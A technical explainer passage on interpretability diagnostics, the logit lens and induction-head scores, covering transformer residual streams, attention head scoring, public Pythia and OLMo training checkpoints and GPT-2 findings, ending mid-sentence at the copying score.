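# Logit-lens and induction-score diagnostics for monitoring transformers during training

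## The parts of a transformer that the two readouts use

The logit lens and the induction score are measurements that researchers take inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models. It predicts the next token of a text (a token is a word or a piece of one), and training adjusts its weights, the numbers in its matrices, to improve its predictions. Both measurements work on a half-trained model as well as on a finished one, so researchers can use them to follow how a model's internals develop during training.

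Trainers normally watch the loss, but a smooth loss curve is poor evidence that no new mechanism has formed. The loss measures how badly the model predicted each token, averaged over a great many tokens. Suppose a new mechanism halves the loss on one token in a hundred. If those tokens were of ordinary difficulty, the average falls by half a percent, which is easy to miss in the noise between batches. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes an explanation for smooth loss curves that Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023. In this explanation, a model picks up many separate abilities, each perhaps abruptly, but the data requires them at different frequencies, and the many small drops in loss add up to a smooth curve.

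The logit lens applies the model's own output stage to the partial result at an intermediate layer to get a next-token prediction. An induction score measures how strongly one attention head, or the whole model, continues a sequence that has already appeared in the context (the text up to the current token).

### The residual stream

The example here is the text "Marie Curie met Marie", with each word treated as one token. A decoder-only transformer, the usual design for language models, predicts the next token at every position using only that position and the ones before it. The position of interest is the last one, the second "Marie", where a sensible continuation is "Curie".

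The model begins by looking the token up in the embedding, a matrix that holds one vector for each item in the vocabulary. In the 1-billion-parameter model that Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024), in *OLMo*, describe, the vocabulary has 50,280 items and each vector has 2,048 numbers. The looked-up vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use this name for the vector to which every layer adds its output:

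h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

where h(l) is the stream on entering layer l, and F is whatever that layer computes (a different function at each layer). F has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron or MLP, which works on each position alone. In the standard arrangement the MLP receives the stream after attention has added to it. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, chose a parallel arrangement for their models, with attention and MLP both working from the same input. The notation hides one thing: the attention part of F also depends on the streams at earlier positions.

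Applying the formula again and again from the bottom gives

h(l) = h(0) + F(h(0)) + F(h(1)) + … + F(h(l−1))

so the stream at any depth is the embedding plus a running total of what the layers so far have written. This is what makes intermediate readings possible. In a model with sixteen layers, the vector after layer 6 has the same length as the vector after layer 16 and differs from it only by ten later additions. A matrix that reads the last vector can therefore take the earlier one as input too. If each layer replaced its input outright, it could re-encode everything in a format of its own, and nobody would have much reason to expect the final matrix to make sense of a middle layer.

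Layers add their outputs to the stream, which makes the reading possible but not necessarily reliable. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons delete information from the stream by writing its negative. They also found that the embedding and the unembedding (the output matrix, described below) mostly use a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions. The other dimensions are free to carry information between layers, and a reading through the output matrix largely misses that information.

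Looking at the 2,048 numbers directly doesn't help either, because one could rotate the whole residual stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model with different numbers but exactly the same behaviour. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as having no privileged basis. A vector from the stream therefore becomes legible only through a matrix that specifies which directions matter, and the unembedding is the one such matrix that every language model already has.

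### Attention heads and MLPs

An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia and OLMo models both have sixteen layers, with eight heads per layer in Pythia and sixteen in OLMo. A head moves information from one position to another, and Elhage and colleagues split this operation into two parts that can be studied separately.

The QK part (for "query" and "key") decides where to look. For the current position i and every position j up to and including i, it computes a score

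s(i,j) = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) / √d

where x_i and x_j are the residual vectors at the two positions, W_Q and W_K are learned matrices, and d is the length of the vectors they produce. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total. The results are the attention weights A(i,j), positive numbers that sum to one for each i.

The OV part (for "output" and "value") decides what to copy. It passes x_j through two more learned matrices, W_V and W_O. The head then adds to the stream at position i the weighted sum

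Σ_j A(i,j) · W_O W_V x_j

At the second "Marie", a head might put a weight of 0.8 on "Curie" and spread the other 0.2 over the remaining positions. It would then write mostly the OV version of "Curie" into the residual stream. If the output matrix maps that vector to a higher logit for "Curie", the prediction shifts toward "Curie". A head that does this because "Curie" followed the earlier "Marie" is an induction head. The scores for individual heads measure where the head attends and how its output changes the prediction.

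Heads in the same layer do not use one another's results, and the layer adds their outputs together. Most code concatenates the heads' results and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this matrix splits into one block per head, so multiplying each head's result by its own block and adding the products gives the same answer. Without this equivalence, a score for a single head would have little meaning.

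The MLP is easier to describe than attention but harder to understand. It multiplies the vector at one position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. It moves nothing between positions, so it has no attention weights to score, but its output is included in every later reading of the stream. Elhage and colleagues developed their account on models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and they called their lack of progress on MLPs a major weakness of the work. The additive structure carries over to full-size models, but the division into a few interpretable heads may not.

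### From the last vector to a probability

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Many models then multiply the result by learned factors, but OLMo does not. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so the same write by a head shifts the prediction less when the rest of the stream is large. Each layer also normalises its own input, a step that the formulas above omit.

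The unembedding then turns the normalised vector into logits, one for each vocabulary item. A logit is an unnormalised score. With a toy vocabulary of three items, the model might give "Curie" a logit of 2, "met" a logit of 1 and "Marie" a logit of 0. Softmax turns these into probabilities,

p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_m exp(z_m)

with z_k the logit of item k, and the three come out at about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 10 to every logit would leave these probabilities unchanged. Only differences between logits carry information, so the statement that a head raises a token's logit says little until one knows what happened to the other logits.

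Elhage and colleagues treat an embedding followed directly by an unembedding, with no layers in between, as a model in its own right. Its only input is the current token, so the best it can do is learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Every larger transformer contains the same direct path, and its layers add their outputs to it. The original 1B OLMo uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. Decoding an embedding directly in that model compares the token's vector with every token's vector, including its own, which tends to favour the token itself over any likely next token. Biderman and colleagues gave Pythia two separate matrices because earlier work suggested that this makes interpretability research easier.

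### Loss and divergence

Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. If "Curie" was correct in the toy example, the loss on that token is −ln 0.67, or about 0.4 nats. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 50,280 items in OLMo's vocabulary would have a loss of ln 50,280, or about 10.8 nats, on every token. An untrained model typically starts near that figure.

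Loss compares a prediction with the truth. To compare two predictions with each other, such as one decoded from a middle layer and the model's final one, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ_k P(k) · ln( P(k) / Q(k) )

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions P and Q agree, and it grows as Q gives low probability to items that are likely under P. If P is the toy prediction and Q gives each of the three items a probability of one third, the divergence is about 0.27 nats. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.31 nats, so published divergences are comparable only if they use the same order. A low divergence doesn't show that either prediction is correct, because two predictions can agree perfectly on the wrong token.

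### Checkpoints, circuits and ablation

A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved during training, for instance after 1,000 steps. A step is one update of the weights on one batch of text. To see how a readout changed during training, one can load the checkpoints in order and run the same inputs through each.

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Barez and colleagues define it more formally as a part of the model's computational graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. The standard example has two nodes, both of which are necessary. A previous-token head in an early layer copies into each position information about the preceding token, and an induction head in a later layer uses that information to find "Curie" from the second "Marie".

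Ablation means removing a component's contribution and measuring what changes. If the logit of "Curie" leads the next-best logit by 3 with a head in place and by 1 when the head's output is set to zero, then the head accounts for 2 of the 3 on that input. Researchers also replace a component's output with its average output or its output on a different text. These choices can give different results from zeroing because the later layers may never have received a vector of zeros from that component during training.

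The scores in the following sections mostly describe what a head appears to do, and ablation is the usual test of whether the model depends on it. Barez and colleagues point out that many behaviours run through redundant pathways, so a small ablation effect does not prove that a head was unused, since another head may have supplied the same information. A large effect shows that the head was necessary in those weights, but not whether it mattered 10,000 steps earlier or whether its appearance caused the ability.

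### Pythia and OLMo

Few developers publish the intermediate states of their models, so most of the evidence about readouts during training comes from the handful that do. The research group EleutherAI led the development of the Pythia family, which has eight model sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All sizes saw the same data in the same order, so small and large models have trained on the same text at any given step. A second set of models was trained on a deduplicated copy of the data. Biderman and colleagues published 154 checkpoints for each model: the untrained weights, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every thousandth step. Each step covers 2,097,152 tokens. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes checkpoints of its OLMo models, usually 1,000 steps apart, along with the training data and logs.

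That difference in spacing determines which models can be used to study early events. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, lists the earliest public checkpoint after training starts at about 2 million tokens for Pythia 1B, 2 billion for the July 2024 version of OLMo 1B, and 20 billion for OLMoE, a related Ai2 model that routes each token through a few of its many sub-networks. Anything that forms within the first billion tokens can be tracked across about ten Pythia checkpoints, but is already present in the first of these OLMo 1B checkpoints. Even Pythia has a wide gap of roughly a billion tokens between steps 512 and 1,000.

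Xu puts the end of the July 2024 OLMo 1B run at step 1,454,000 and 3,048 billion tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens per step. At that rate, step 1,000 falls at about 2 billion tokens, although the loading example in Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024) labels it as 4 billion. The 4 billion figure is correct for step 1,000 of the original 1B OLMo, which used batches of about 4 million tokens.

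Later releases cover early training slightly better. For OLMo 2 1B, Ai2 published a separate early-training set, which *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) describes as 37 checkpoints from step 0 to step 36,000, about 76 billion tokens. These checkpoints come from a new run that began with the official starting weights, and Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* warns that its performance may differ slightly from the original's. OLMo 3 7B also has a step 0 checkpoint, which *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used, and its next checkpoint is at step 1,000. An untrained checkpoint can show that a mechanism was absent at the start, but not when it appeared during the 2 or 4 billion tokens before the next checkpoint.

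| Model | First checkpoint after training starts | Spacing after that |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, all sizes | 2.1 million tokens | doubling to step 512, then every 2.1 billion |
| OLMo 1B (July 2024) | 2 billion | about 2 billion |
| OLMo 2 1B, early-training set | about 2 billion | about 2 billion |
| OLMo 3 7B | about 4 billion | about 4 billion |
| Apertus 8B | about 210 billion | about 210 billion |

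The last two rows follow *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026). Apertus, another openly released model, is an example of how widely spaced public checkpoints can be. A study may also use fewer checkpoints than were released. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) used about twenty per model, at a granularity of roughly 20 billion tokens, to keep several model families comparable. That is enough to study the order in which skills appear over a trillion tokens, but it would miss anything that starts and finishes within the first few billion.

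Very early checkpoints also cause a numerical problem. Their weights are nearly random, and some of the attention values they produce are too small for the 16-bit format, so any score that divides by those values becomes undefined. Xu therefore had to run the very early Pythia 1B checkpoints in 32-bit arithmetic.

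## 2020: decoding intermediate layers with the logit lens

In 2020, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The technique decodes vectors from a model's middle layers as if they had come from its last layer. In GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had released the year before, the middle layers often gave a sensible guess at the next token, even though training had applied the output stage only to the final vector.

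### From a middle layer to a prediction

The procedure has four steps. One picks a position in the text and a layer l, and then:

1. runs the model and keeps h(l), the residual vector at that position on entering layer l;
2. applies the model's final normalisation to it;
3. multiplies the result by the unembedding W_U;
4. applies softmax to the resulting logits.

In one line,

p_l = softmax( W_U · Norm(h(l)) )

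Every matrix in this formula already exists in the model, so the lens needs no training, unlike a probe, which is a small classifier that researchers train to extract some property from a vector. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of transformers that run the same layers repeatedly, therefore uses the lens to test whether an intermediate result already lines up with the model's own output space.

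Implementations differ in step 2. nostalgebraist normalised the vectors but left out the learned transformation that GPT-2 applies next, while most later work includes it. Including it makes the reading after the last layer equal the model's actual output, so comparing the two can reveal bugs in the code.

The formula follows from the running total in the previous section. In a model with L layers, the final vector is

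h(L) = h(l) + F(h(l)) + F(h(l+1)) + … + F(h(L−1))

and the model's real logits are W_U · Norm(h(L)). Deleting every term after h(l) leaves the lens. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive it this way, as the full model with all later updates set to zero. A reading at layer l is thus the answer to a hypothetical question: what would the model predict if the remaining layers wrote nothing? Belrose and colleagues call zero a somewhat arbitrary choice. If the later layers add much the same vector on every text, the model can come to rely on that vector as a constant, and the lens throws it away.

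The arithmetic is easier to see in a toy model with a residual stream of two numbers, a vocabulary of three words and no normalisation. The unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog" and (−1, −1) for "fish". Each word's logit is the dot product of the residual stream with that word's vector.

| | State | Logits (cat, dog, fish) | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.2, 0.4, −0.6 | 0.37, 0.46, 0.17 |
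| Last layer | (2.0, 0.5) | 2.0, 0.5, −2.5 | 0.81, 0.18, 0.01 |

The layers between the two readings added (1.8, 0.1) to the stream. With that addition the model predicts cat, and without it dog, narrowly.

### What to read off at each layer

Most of the post's examples use the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, 1,600 numbers per residual vector and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For a text of twenty tokens, the logit lens produces a distribution at each of 960 layer-and-position pairs, or about 48 million probabilities in total. That is too many to read directly, so researchers reduce each distribution to one or two numbers, and their choice of numbers affects what they find.

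The simplest thing to read from the logit lens is the top token. Researchers usually print it in a grid of layers against positions and colour each cell by a second quantity. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes this convention along with a browser tool for beginners. In the toy model, the top token changes from "dog" to "cat", which makes the change look more drastic than it was because "cat" was already a close second.

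Tracking the rank of the final answer fixes this problem, with "cat" moving from rank 2 to rank 1. nostalgebraist ranked the model's own final top prediction, which may differ from the next token in the text, so the rank shows how early the model reaches its answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Rank also accounts for how many continuations are plausible in a given context. *LLM Microscope* (2025) points out that a token with a probability of 0.01 may be the top candidate after a vague phrase but rank far lower after a specific one.

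Taking the cross-entropy on the true next token at each layer gives a loss per layer, which measures correctness. If "cat" is the correct token, the losses in the toy example are 0.98 and 0.21 nats.

The KL divergence uses the whole distribution. Computed as D(final‖layer), it is 0.43 nats for the toy middle layer. It is always zero for the last layer, because that layer's distribution is the final distribution.

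Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H = −Σ_k p(k) · ln p(k)

Entropy falls from 1.03 nats to 0.52 in the toy model, where an even three-way split would give 1.10. It can be computed without a target token or a final distribution to compare with, but a middle layer can have very low entropy and still give the highest probability to a token that isn't the model's final prediction.

The last common reading is the layer at which the final answer becomes the top token, which can be defined in two ways. Suppose "cat" becomes the top token at layer 5, "dog" replaces it at layer 7, and "cat" is on top again from layer 9 to the end. The first layer at which the answer is on top is 5. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) uses a stricter definition, the settling layer, which is the earliest layer from which the final top token stays on top. In this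 example it is 9. A paper that reports "the layer where the model decides" could mean either one.

### Guesses in the middle of GPT-2

nostalgebraist ran the lens on part of the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3. The very early layers sometimes gave nonsense. Then came shallow guesses, words of the right part of speech or register, and after them better ones, though some texts skipped a stage. After "GPT-3, an", the early guesses included "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", a middle layer completed the word as "autoreceptor" before the later layers settled on the correct "autoregressive". After "model with 175" the early guess was "million", and the model finally chose a comma, when the right answer was "billion".

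In most cases, the final answer already ranked high by the middle layers, even where it was not yet the top prediction. nostalgebraist concluded that the model forms a "pretty good guess" partway through the layers and that the later layers refine it. Belrose and colleagues likewise describe GPT-2's decoded distributions as converging roughly monotonically on the final one.

The post supports this with plots of a few passages, which is weak evidence for a general claim. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) reports how often the lens's top token is the true next token in the twelve-layer GPT-2 Small, averaged over 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text.

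| Reading taken after | Top token correct |
|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% |
| Layer 1 | 3.0% |
| Layer 4 | 5.0% |
| Layer 7 | 10.8% |
| Layer 9 | 22.7% |
| Layer 11 | 34.4% |
| Layer 12 | 39.0% |

The steady rise agrees with the post, but the middle layers seem less impressive here, since the last five layers account for 28 of the final 39 percentage points. The depth at which an answer appears also varies widely between tokens. In Balogh's examples, "Lincoln" is the top prediction after "Abraham" from the first layer, while "second", as the unit in the speed of light, becomes the top prediction only at the last layer.

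Newer models appear to settle on their predictions even later. Hu measured settling layers in six open models of 7 to 21 billion parameters while they generated text. The share of tokens that settled only in the last quarter of the layers ranged from 33% in Llama 3.1 8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B, and exceeded half in five of the six models. Llama's figure may be low partly because it got stuck in a loop in one 2,048-token run, using only 45 distinct tokens, and repetitive text is easy to predict.

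These numbers are consistent with the 2020 claim, since a token can rank second from the middle of the model onward and become the top prediction only at the very end. Hu found that entropy dropped in the middle layers, before the top token settled, which fits the idea that the model narrows the candidates early and selects one late. The numbers do rule out the stronger reading that the later layers only refine a prediction already made.

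### The disappearing input

GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so decoding the embedding itself mostly returns the input token. The post's other main finding was that this token drops out of the top guesses after a single layer. By KL divergence, the decoded distribution at that point is already closer to the final output, 47 layers later, than to the input. nostalgebraist had expected a gradual change through the middle layers, with early layers resembling the input and late layers the output.

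A few months earlier, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, had made nearly the same measurement on BERT and got the opposite result. When they applied BERT's output layer to its hidden layers on unmasked text, they recovered the input sentence, with over 80% of tokens correct at the intermediate layers of most of the models they tried. The difference in training explains the contrast. BERT learns to restore masked tokens, so its sensible output at an unmasked position is the token already there. GPT-2 has to output the next token, so a layer where a position still decodes to its own input has made no visible progress.

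The word "closer" was a problem because, as a commenter named Gurkenglas objected, KL divergence is not a distance. It depends on the order of the two distributions. It also does not obey the triangle inequality, so one cannot picture the layers as points along a path and compare the lengths of the steps. nostalgebraist accepted this in an addendum and called the original picture misleading.

The toy model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the input token is fish, and decoding its embedding gives cat and dog a probability of one millionth each and fish the rest. Then D(final‖input) is about 13.2 nats, because the final distribution puts nearly all its weight on tokens that have almost no probability in the input distribution. D(input‖final) is only about 4.7 nats. Moving the input distribution's remaining probability onto fish would increase the first number without limit and leave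 the second at about 4.7. The original plots used the first order, with an input distribution that put almost all its probability on one token, so the gap between the input and everything else was bound to look huge.

When nostalgebraist plotted D(input‖layer) instead, the jump after the first layer was much smaller but still present. Similarly, the input token's rank often stayed in the hundreds or thousands, whereas a random token's rank would average about 25,000 in that vocabulary. The input token drops from the top of the ranking immediately, but "vanishes" is too strong a word. Some tokens also persisted much more than others, depending on context. For example, three commas in the same passage persisted to quite different degrees.

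### Copying that appears late

A rare word is a good test of whether the model retains its input, because the model can hardly guess it from general knowledge and has to copy it. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that opened with "Sometimes, when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter." The next sentence began "Other times, when people say", and the obvious next word was "plasma".

GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but in the lens the word ranked far down the list at that position until the very last layers, where it rose to the top. This surprised nostalgebraist, since the phrase before the word repeats verbatim and a simple rule ("if the text is repeating, keep repeating it") would have given the answer straight away.

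In the addendum, nostalgebraist looked at the position of the first "plasma", the source of the copy. There the input token kept a strikingly good rank through the layers, unlike most tokens. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve a token when it is rare or surprising, so that later layers can fetch it. But in the same post, the tokens "G" and "PT" from the first appearance of "GPT" in the GPT-3 abstract were not well preserved, though they should have been surprising too.

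A second, more extreme example of repetition was a text that repeated the same passage over and over, as language models sometimes do when they fall into a loop. The logit lens decoded the repeating continuation from the upper half of GPT-2's layers but not from the lower half, even after several repetitions.

The lens can't establish that the lower layers have no information about the repetition, because it decodes one position at a time. At the second "say", the stream can't contain "plasma" as a prediction until some attention head has copied the word over from its first occurrence, and the lens detects only the result of that copying. Earlier layers may have prepared for it at other positions. In the two-head circuit described in the previous section, a previous-token head first marks the position of "plasma" with the information that "say" came before it, and that mark need not decode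 into a recognisable word. The lens therefore shows a layer by which the copying has taken effect, but not the layer where the process began. nostalgebraist did not identify the components responsible and reported in the comments having no idea how the model did it.

### Why the middle layers decode at all

The lens did not have to work. One can imagine a model that computes exactly what GPT-2 computes but rotates the residual stream by some arbitrary amount at every layer. All the information would survive, and the unembedding would make nonsense of everything except the last vector. (The single rotation of the whole stream in the previous section was harmless; here each layer applies its own.)

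nostalgebraist gave two reasons why training does not produce such a model. The first is the residual connection, which makes it easy to leave the vector alone: F writes nothing. To rotate the vector, F would have to write the whole difference between the old vector and the rotated one, which is a large update that does nothing for the prediction. Layers therefore tend to keep the same directions for the same purposes unless there is a reason to change.

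The second is weight decay, a training penalty that grows with the sum of the squared weights. Squaring favours many small changes over one large one. A single layer making a change of size 1 incurs a penalty of 1² = 1, while ten layers making changes of 0.1 each incur a total of 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. This example treats the size of the weights as the size of the change, which is only roughly right, but it gives a reason to expect gradual refinement.

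Together these explain a smooth path through the layers but, as the post admits, not the abrupt start. One commenter found the jump unsurprising because the embedding contains a single word, and the first layer brings in hundreds of words of context. That seems a reasonable explanation for why the first step is the biggest. It explains less well why some of the earliest readings are odd words such as "Garland", since even a guess from one word of context should do better. The decoding itself may be causing those odd readings. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that uncommon tokens dominate the lens's top guesses in early layers and attributes this to the lens failing to decode those layers.

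Evidence also suggests that the architecture is not the whole explanation. Kao and colleagues judged that residual connections and normalisation were not enough to explain their BERT result, because two sizes of BERT share both features but decode very differently, especially in the early layers. The lens later failed on several other model families with residual connections, which led Belrose and colleagues to put a trained map in front of the unembedding. Its performance varies between models, so it has to be checked for each one.

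### What the lens leaves out

nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" as a caution: it is one way of extracting information from the activations, and other information may be present that logits over tokens cannot express.

Adding a third number to the toy stream shows how the lens can miss information. Let the unembedding vectors be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 0). The states (0.2, 0.4, 0) and (0.2, 0.4, 5) now give the same probabilities, 0.37, 0.46 and 0.17, although a later layer could use the 5 in the second state to strongly increase the logit for cat. With normalisation, the 5 would flatten the distribution because it increases the divisor, but the output still wouldn't show how a later layer might use it. A real unembedding seldom ignores a direction completely, but it can give one so little weight that the effect is much the same.

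The opposite error is to assume that the model uses a token because it appears in the lens. Lincroft and colleagues note that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10. Even a token that survives to the output may play no part in the computation after it first appears. *Beyond the Training Horizon* therefore treats a high lens reading as evidence about what a vector represents, and pairs it with experiments that alter the vector and measure whether the model's later computation changes.

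## 2021–2022: induction heads and the scores that detect them

The logit lens showed that GPT-2 copied "plasma" from earlier in the text, but not how. In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues described a mechanism for this kind of copying in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. They called the heads that do the copying induction heads. A few months later, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) redefined these heads by their behaviour on a simple test, so that researchers could look for them in a model of any size.

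### Two heads in sequence

Researchers usually write the pattern as A B … A → B. In "Marie Curie met Marie", A is "Marie" and B is "Curie". The previous-token head writes "preceded by Marie" into the residual stream at position 2, in directions that the token "Curie" does not use. The induction head forms its query from the current token, "Marie", and its keys from this previous-token information, so the query at position 4 matches the key at position 2. Its OV circuit then reads "Curie" from position 2 and raises the logit of "Curie". The identity of "Curie" determines what the head copies but has little effect on the attention weights.

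In the simplest version of the circuit, the induction head's attention score from position i to position j is roughly

s(i,j) ≈ t(i) · W t(j−1)

where t(i) is a vector with a 1 for the token at position i and 0 for every other vocabulary item. W is the product of the embedding, the previous-token head's OV matrices and the induction head's QK matrices. If W has large positive numbers on its diagonal, the score is high whenever the token before j is the same as the current token. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement, in which an earlier head's output feeds a later head's keys, K-composition.

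If the current token has not appeared before, an induction head attends mostly to the first token of the text, where it reads a very small vector and so adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

This is the minimal circuit for an induction head, but models have others. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a second mechanism, called pointer arithmetic. A head in an earlier layer, at position 4, attends to the first "Marie" and copies its position, 1. The induction head's query then shifts that position forward by one, so the head attends to position 2. This mechanism works only in models that add position information to the residual stream, as GPT-2 does. The 2021 circuit may therefore not be the one that copied "plasma".

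### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, the queries and keys come straight from the embeddings, so the score s(i,j) can depend on the tokens at i and j and on their positions, but not on the token before j, because no earlier head has copied information about it to position j.

Take two texts, each with a different correct continuation:

- "red car blue van red", which should continue with "car";
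- "blue car red van red", which should continue with "van".

In both texts, "car" is at position 2, "van" at position 4 and the final "red" at position 5. A head in a one-layer model therefore computes the same score for "car" in both texts, and the same score for "van". After softmax, the ratio between their weights is also the same in both texts, so the head gives more weight to the same word each time and is wrong in one of them. In a two-layer model, the previous-token head marks "car" as preceded by "red" in the first text and by "blue" in the second.

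The restriction applies to models of ordinary width. One layer can do the task if the model's width grows exponentially, according to a theoretical result cited in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025).

One-layer models also copy, but more crudely. In the one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied. Each attended back to tokens that could plausibly follow the current one and raised their logits. For example, "Ralph" is often a single token when a space precedes it, but splits into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. A head at "R" can attend back to an earlier single-token "Ralph" and predict "alph".

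The output looks like induction, but the model has learned an association between those particular tokens. Elhage and colleagues call this a skip-trigram because it links an earlier token, the current token and the next one. Skip-trigrams also lead to a characteristic error. If one head raises the logit of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at", it must also raise the logit of "bay" after "keep … in", because what it writes depends only on the token it attends to. An induction head needs no learned association between A and B, so it should also work on tokens that never occur together in the training data.

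### Why the tests use random tokens

Ordinary text is a poor test for induction. If a model predicts "Curie" after the second "Marie", the prediction may come from an association between the two words stored in the embedding and unembedding alone, or from a skip-trigram head that attended to the earlier "Curie" as a plausible next word.

The standard test therefore repeats a block of random tokens. The statistics of language don't help predict these tokens, but in the second copy, the order of the first copy determines every next token. Elhage and colleagues ran their two-layer model on a random sequence repeated three times, and its induction heads still attended to the right tokens, even though the input looked nothing like the training data.

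Olsson and colleagues made this test the basis of their definition. On a repeated random sequence, an induction head has two properties:

- prefix matching: it attends to the token that came after the earlier occurrence of the current token;
- copying: its output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

Heads have these properties to varying degrees, and the definition sets no cutoff.

*Some common confusion about induction heads*, a post by a researcher who had worked at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, notes that the term "induction head" now has two definitions. The 2021 definition describes a mechanism in a small model, while the 2022 definition describes behaviour on random tokens. A head in the 28th layer of a 10-billion-parameter model can meet the 2022 definition even if nobody knows how it works. All the scores below measure behaviour.

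### Prefix matching: where the head attends

Let the block have T tokens and appear twice, so that positions 1 to T are the first copy and T+1 to 2T the second. The token at position i in the second copy first appeared at i−T, and the token after that one is at i−(T−1). The prefix-matching score of a head is its average attention to that position:

PM = (1/T) · Σ A(i, i−(T−1)), for i from T+1 to 2T

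With T = 4 and the block "w x y z", the model reads "w x y z w x y z". Suppose a head has these attention weights:

| Current position | Current token | Position to attend to | Token there | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | w | 2 | x | 0.8 |
| 6 | x | 3 | y | 0.7 |
| 7 | y | 4 | z | 0.9 |
| 8 | z | 5 | w | 0.6 |

The score is (0.8 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.75. The target in the last row is in the second copy because the token after the first z is the w at position 5.

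At position i, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives 1/i to each position it can attend to. For T = 50, a common choice, that head scores about 0.014, so 0.75 would be more than fifty times the uniform level. For T = 4 it scores about 0.16, which makes scores from very short blocks harder to interpret. Aoyama and colleagues use T = 50, following the TransformerLens software library, and shorten the block for models whose context cannot hold 100 tokens.

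The offset is easy to get wrong by one. Position i−T contains the earlier copy of the current token, and some heads attend there, including the first head in the pointer-arithmetic mechanism. With i−T in the formula, such a head would score near 1 and a perfect induction head would score 0. Adding a start-of-text token moves every position by one but leaves the offset unchanged. Computing the score at both offsets is a quick way to check the code.

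Descriptions in words are just as easy to get wrong, so the formula is a safer guide. In September 2022, Olsson and colleagues corrected their definition of prefix matching in two places. They had written that the head attends to tokens "preceded by the current token", and they changed this to "followed by". Read literally, the new wording describes the token before the earlier A in the sequence A B … A, but according to the next sentence of the definition, the head attends to B, the token that induction predicts. *Some common confusion about induction heads* describes the score as attention to the earlier A.

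Olsson and colleagues used a different input, a start-of-text token followed by four copies of a block of 25 random tokens, with the most and least common tokens excluded. They averaged the score over ten such sequences. By the fourth copy, a token has three earlier occurrences, and a head may divide its attention among the tokens that followed them. The paper describes the score as the average of all the matching attention weights. Taken literally, that could never exceed 0.5, because the 150 matching weights are spread over 75 positions, and those at each position sum to at most 1. The paper reports scores as high as 0.94, so the code presumably adds up the matching weights at each position before averaging. Uniform attention would then score about 0.03, roughly double the figure for a 50-token block shown twice.

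The previous-token score, which detects the other half of the circuit, is simpler. It is the average of A(i, i−1) over a text. Olsson and colleagues compute it on ordinary training text because it doesn't depend on repetition.

### Copying: what the head writes

Attention weights show where a head reads but not what it does with the information. For that, researchers use direct logit attribution, which passes one head's output through the unembedding. The contribution that a head at position i makes to the logit of vocabulary item k by reading position j is

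a(i,j,k) = A(i,j) · u(k) · W_O W_V x(j)

where u(k) is the unembedding vector of item k, and x(j) is the (normalised) stream that the head reads at j. Adding up the contributions from all j gives the head's total direct effect on the logit of k. Since only differences between logits matter, Olsson and colleagues then subtract the average over all vocabulary items.

Suppose a head gives "Curie" an attention weight of 0.8, and its OV part turns "Curie" into a vector that raises the logit of "Curie" by 5 above the average. The head's direct contribution is then 0.8 × 5 = 4. Converting this to the units of the model's actual logits also requires the final normalisation, with the divisor computed from the whole residual stream.

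Direct logit attribution resembles the logit lens, but it decodes a single term of the residual stream rather than the running total. Elhage and colleagues discuss this connection and prefer to work with the separate terms, since the stream is only their sum. Both methods miss effects that pass through later layers, since direct attribution counts only what goes straight from the head to the unembedding and the lens likewise skips the remaining layers.

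The copying score turns direct attribution into one number per head. Olsson and colleagues compute it as follows:

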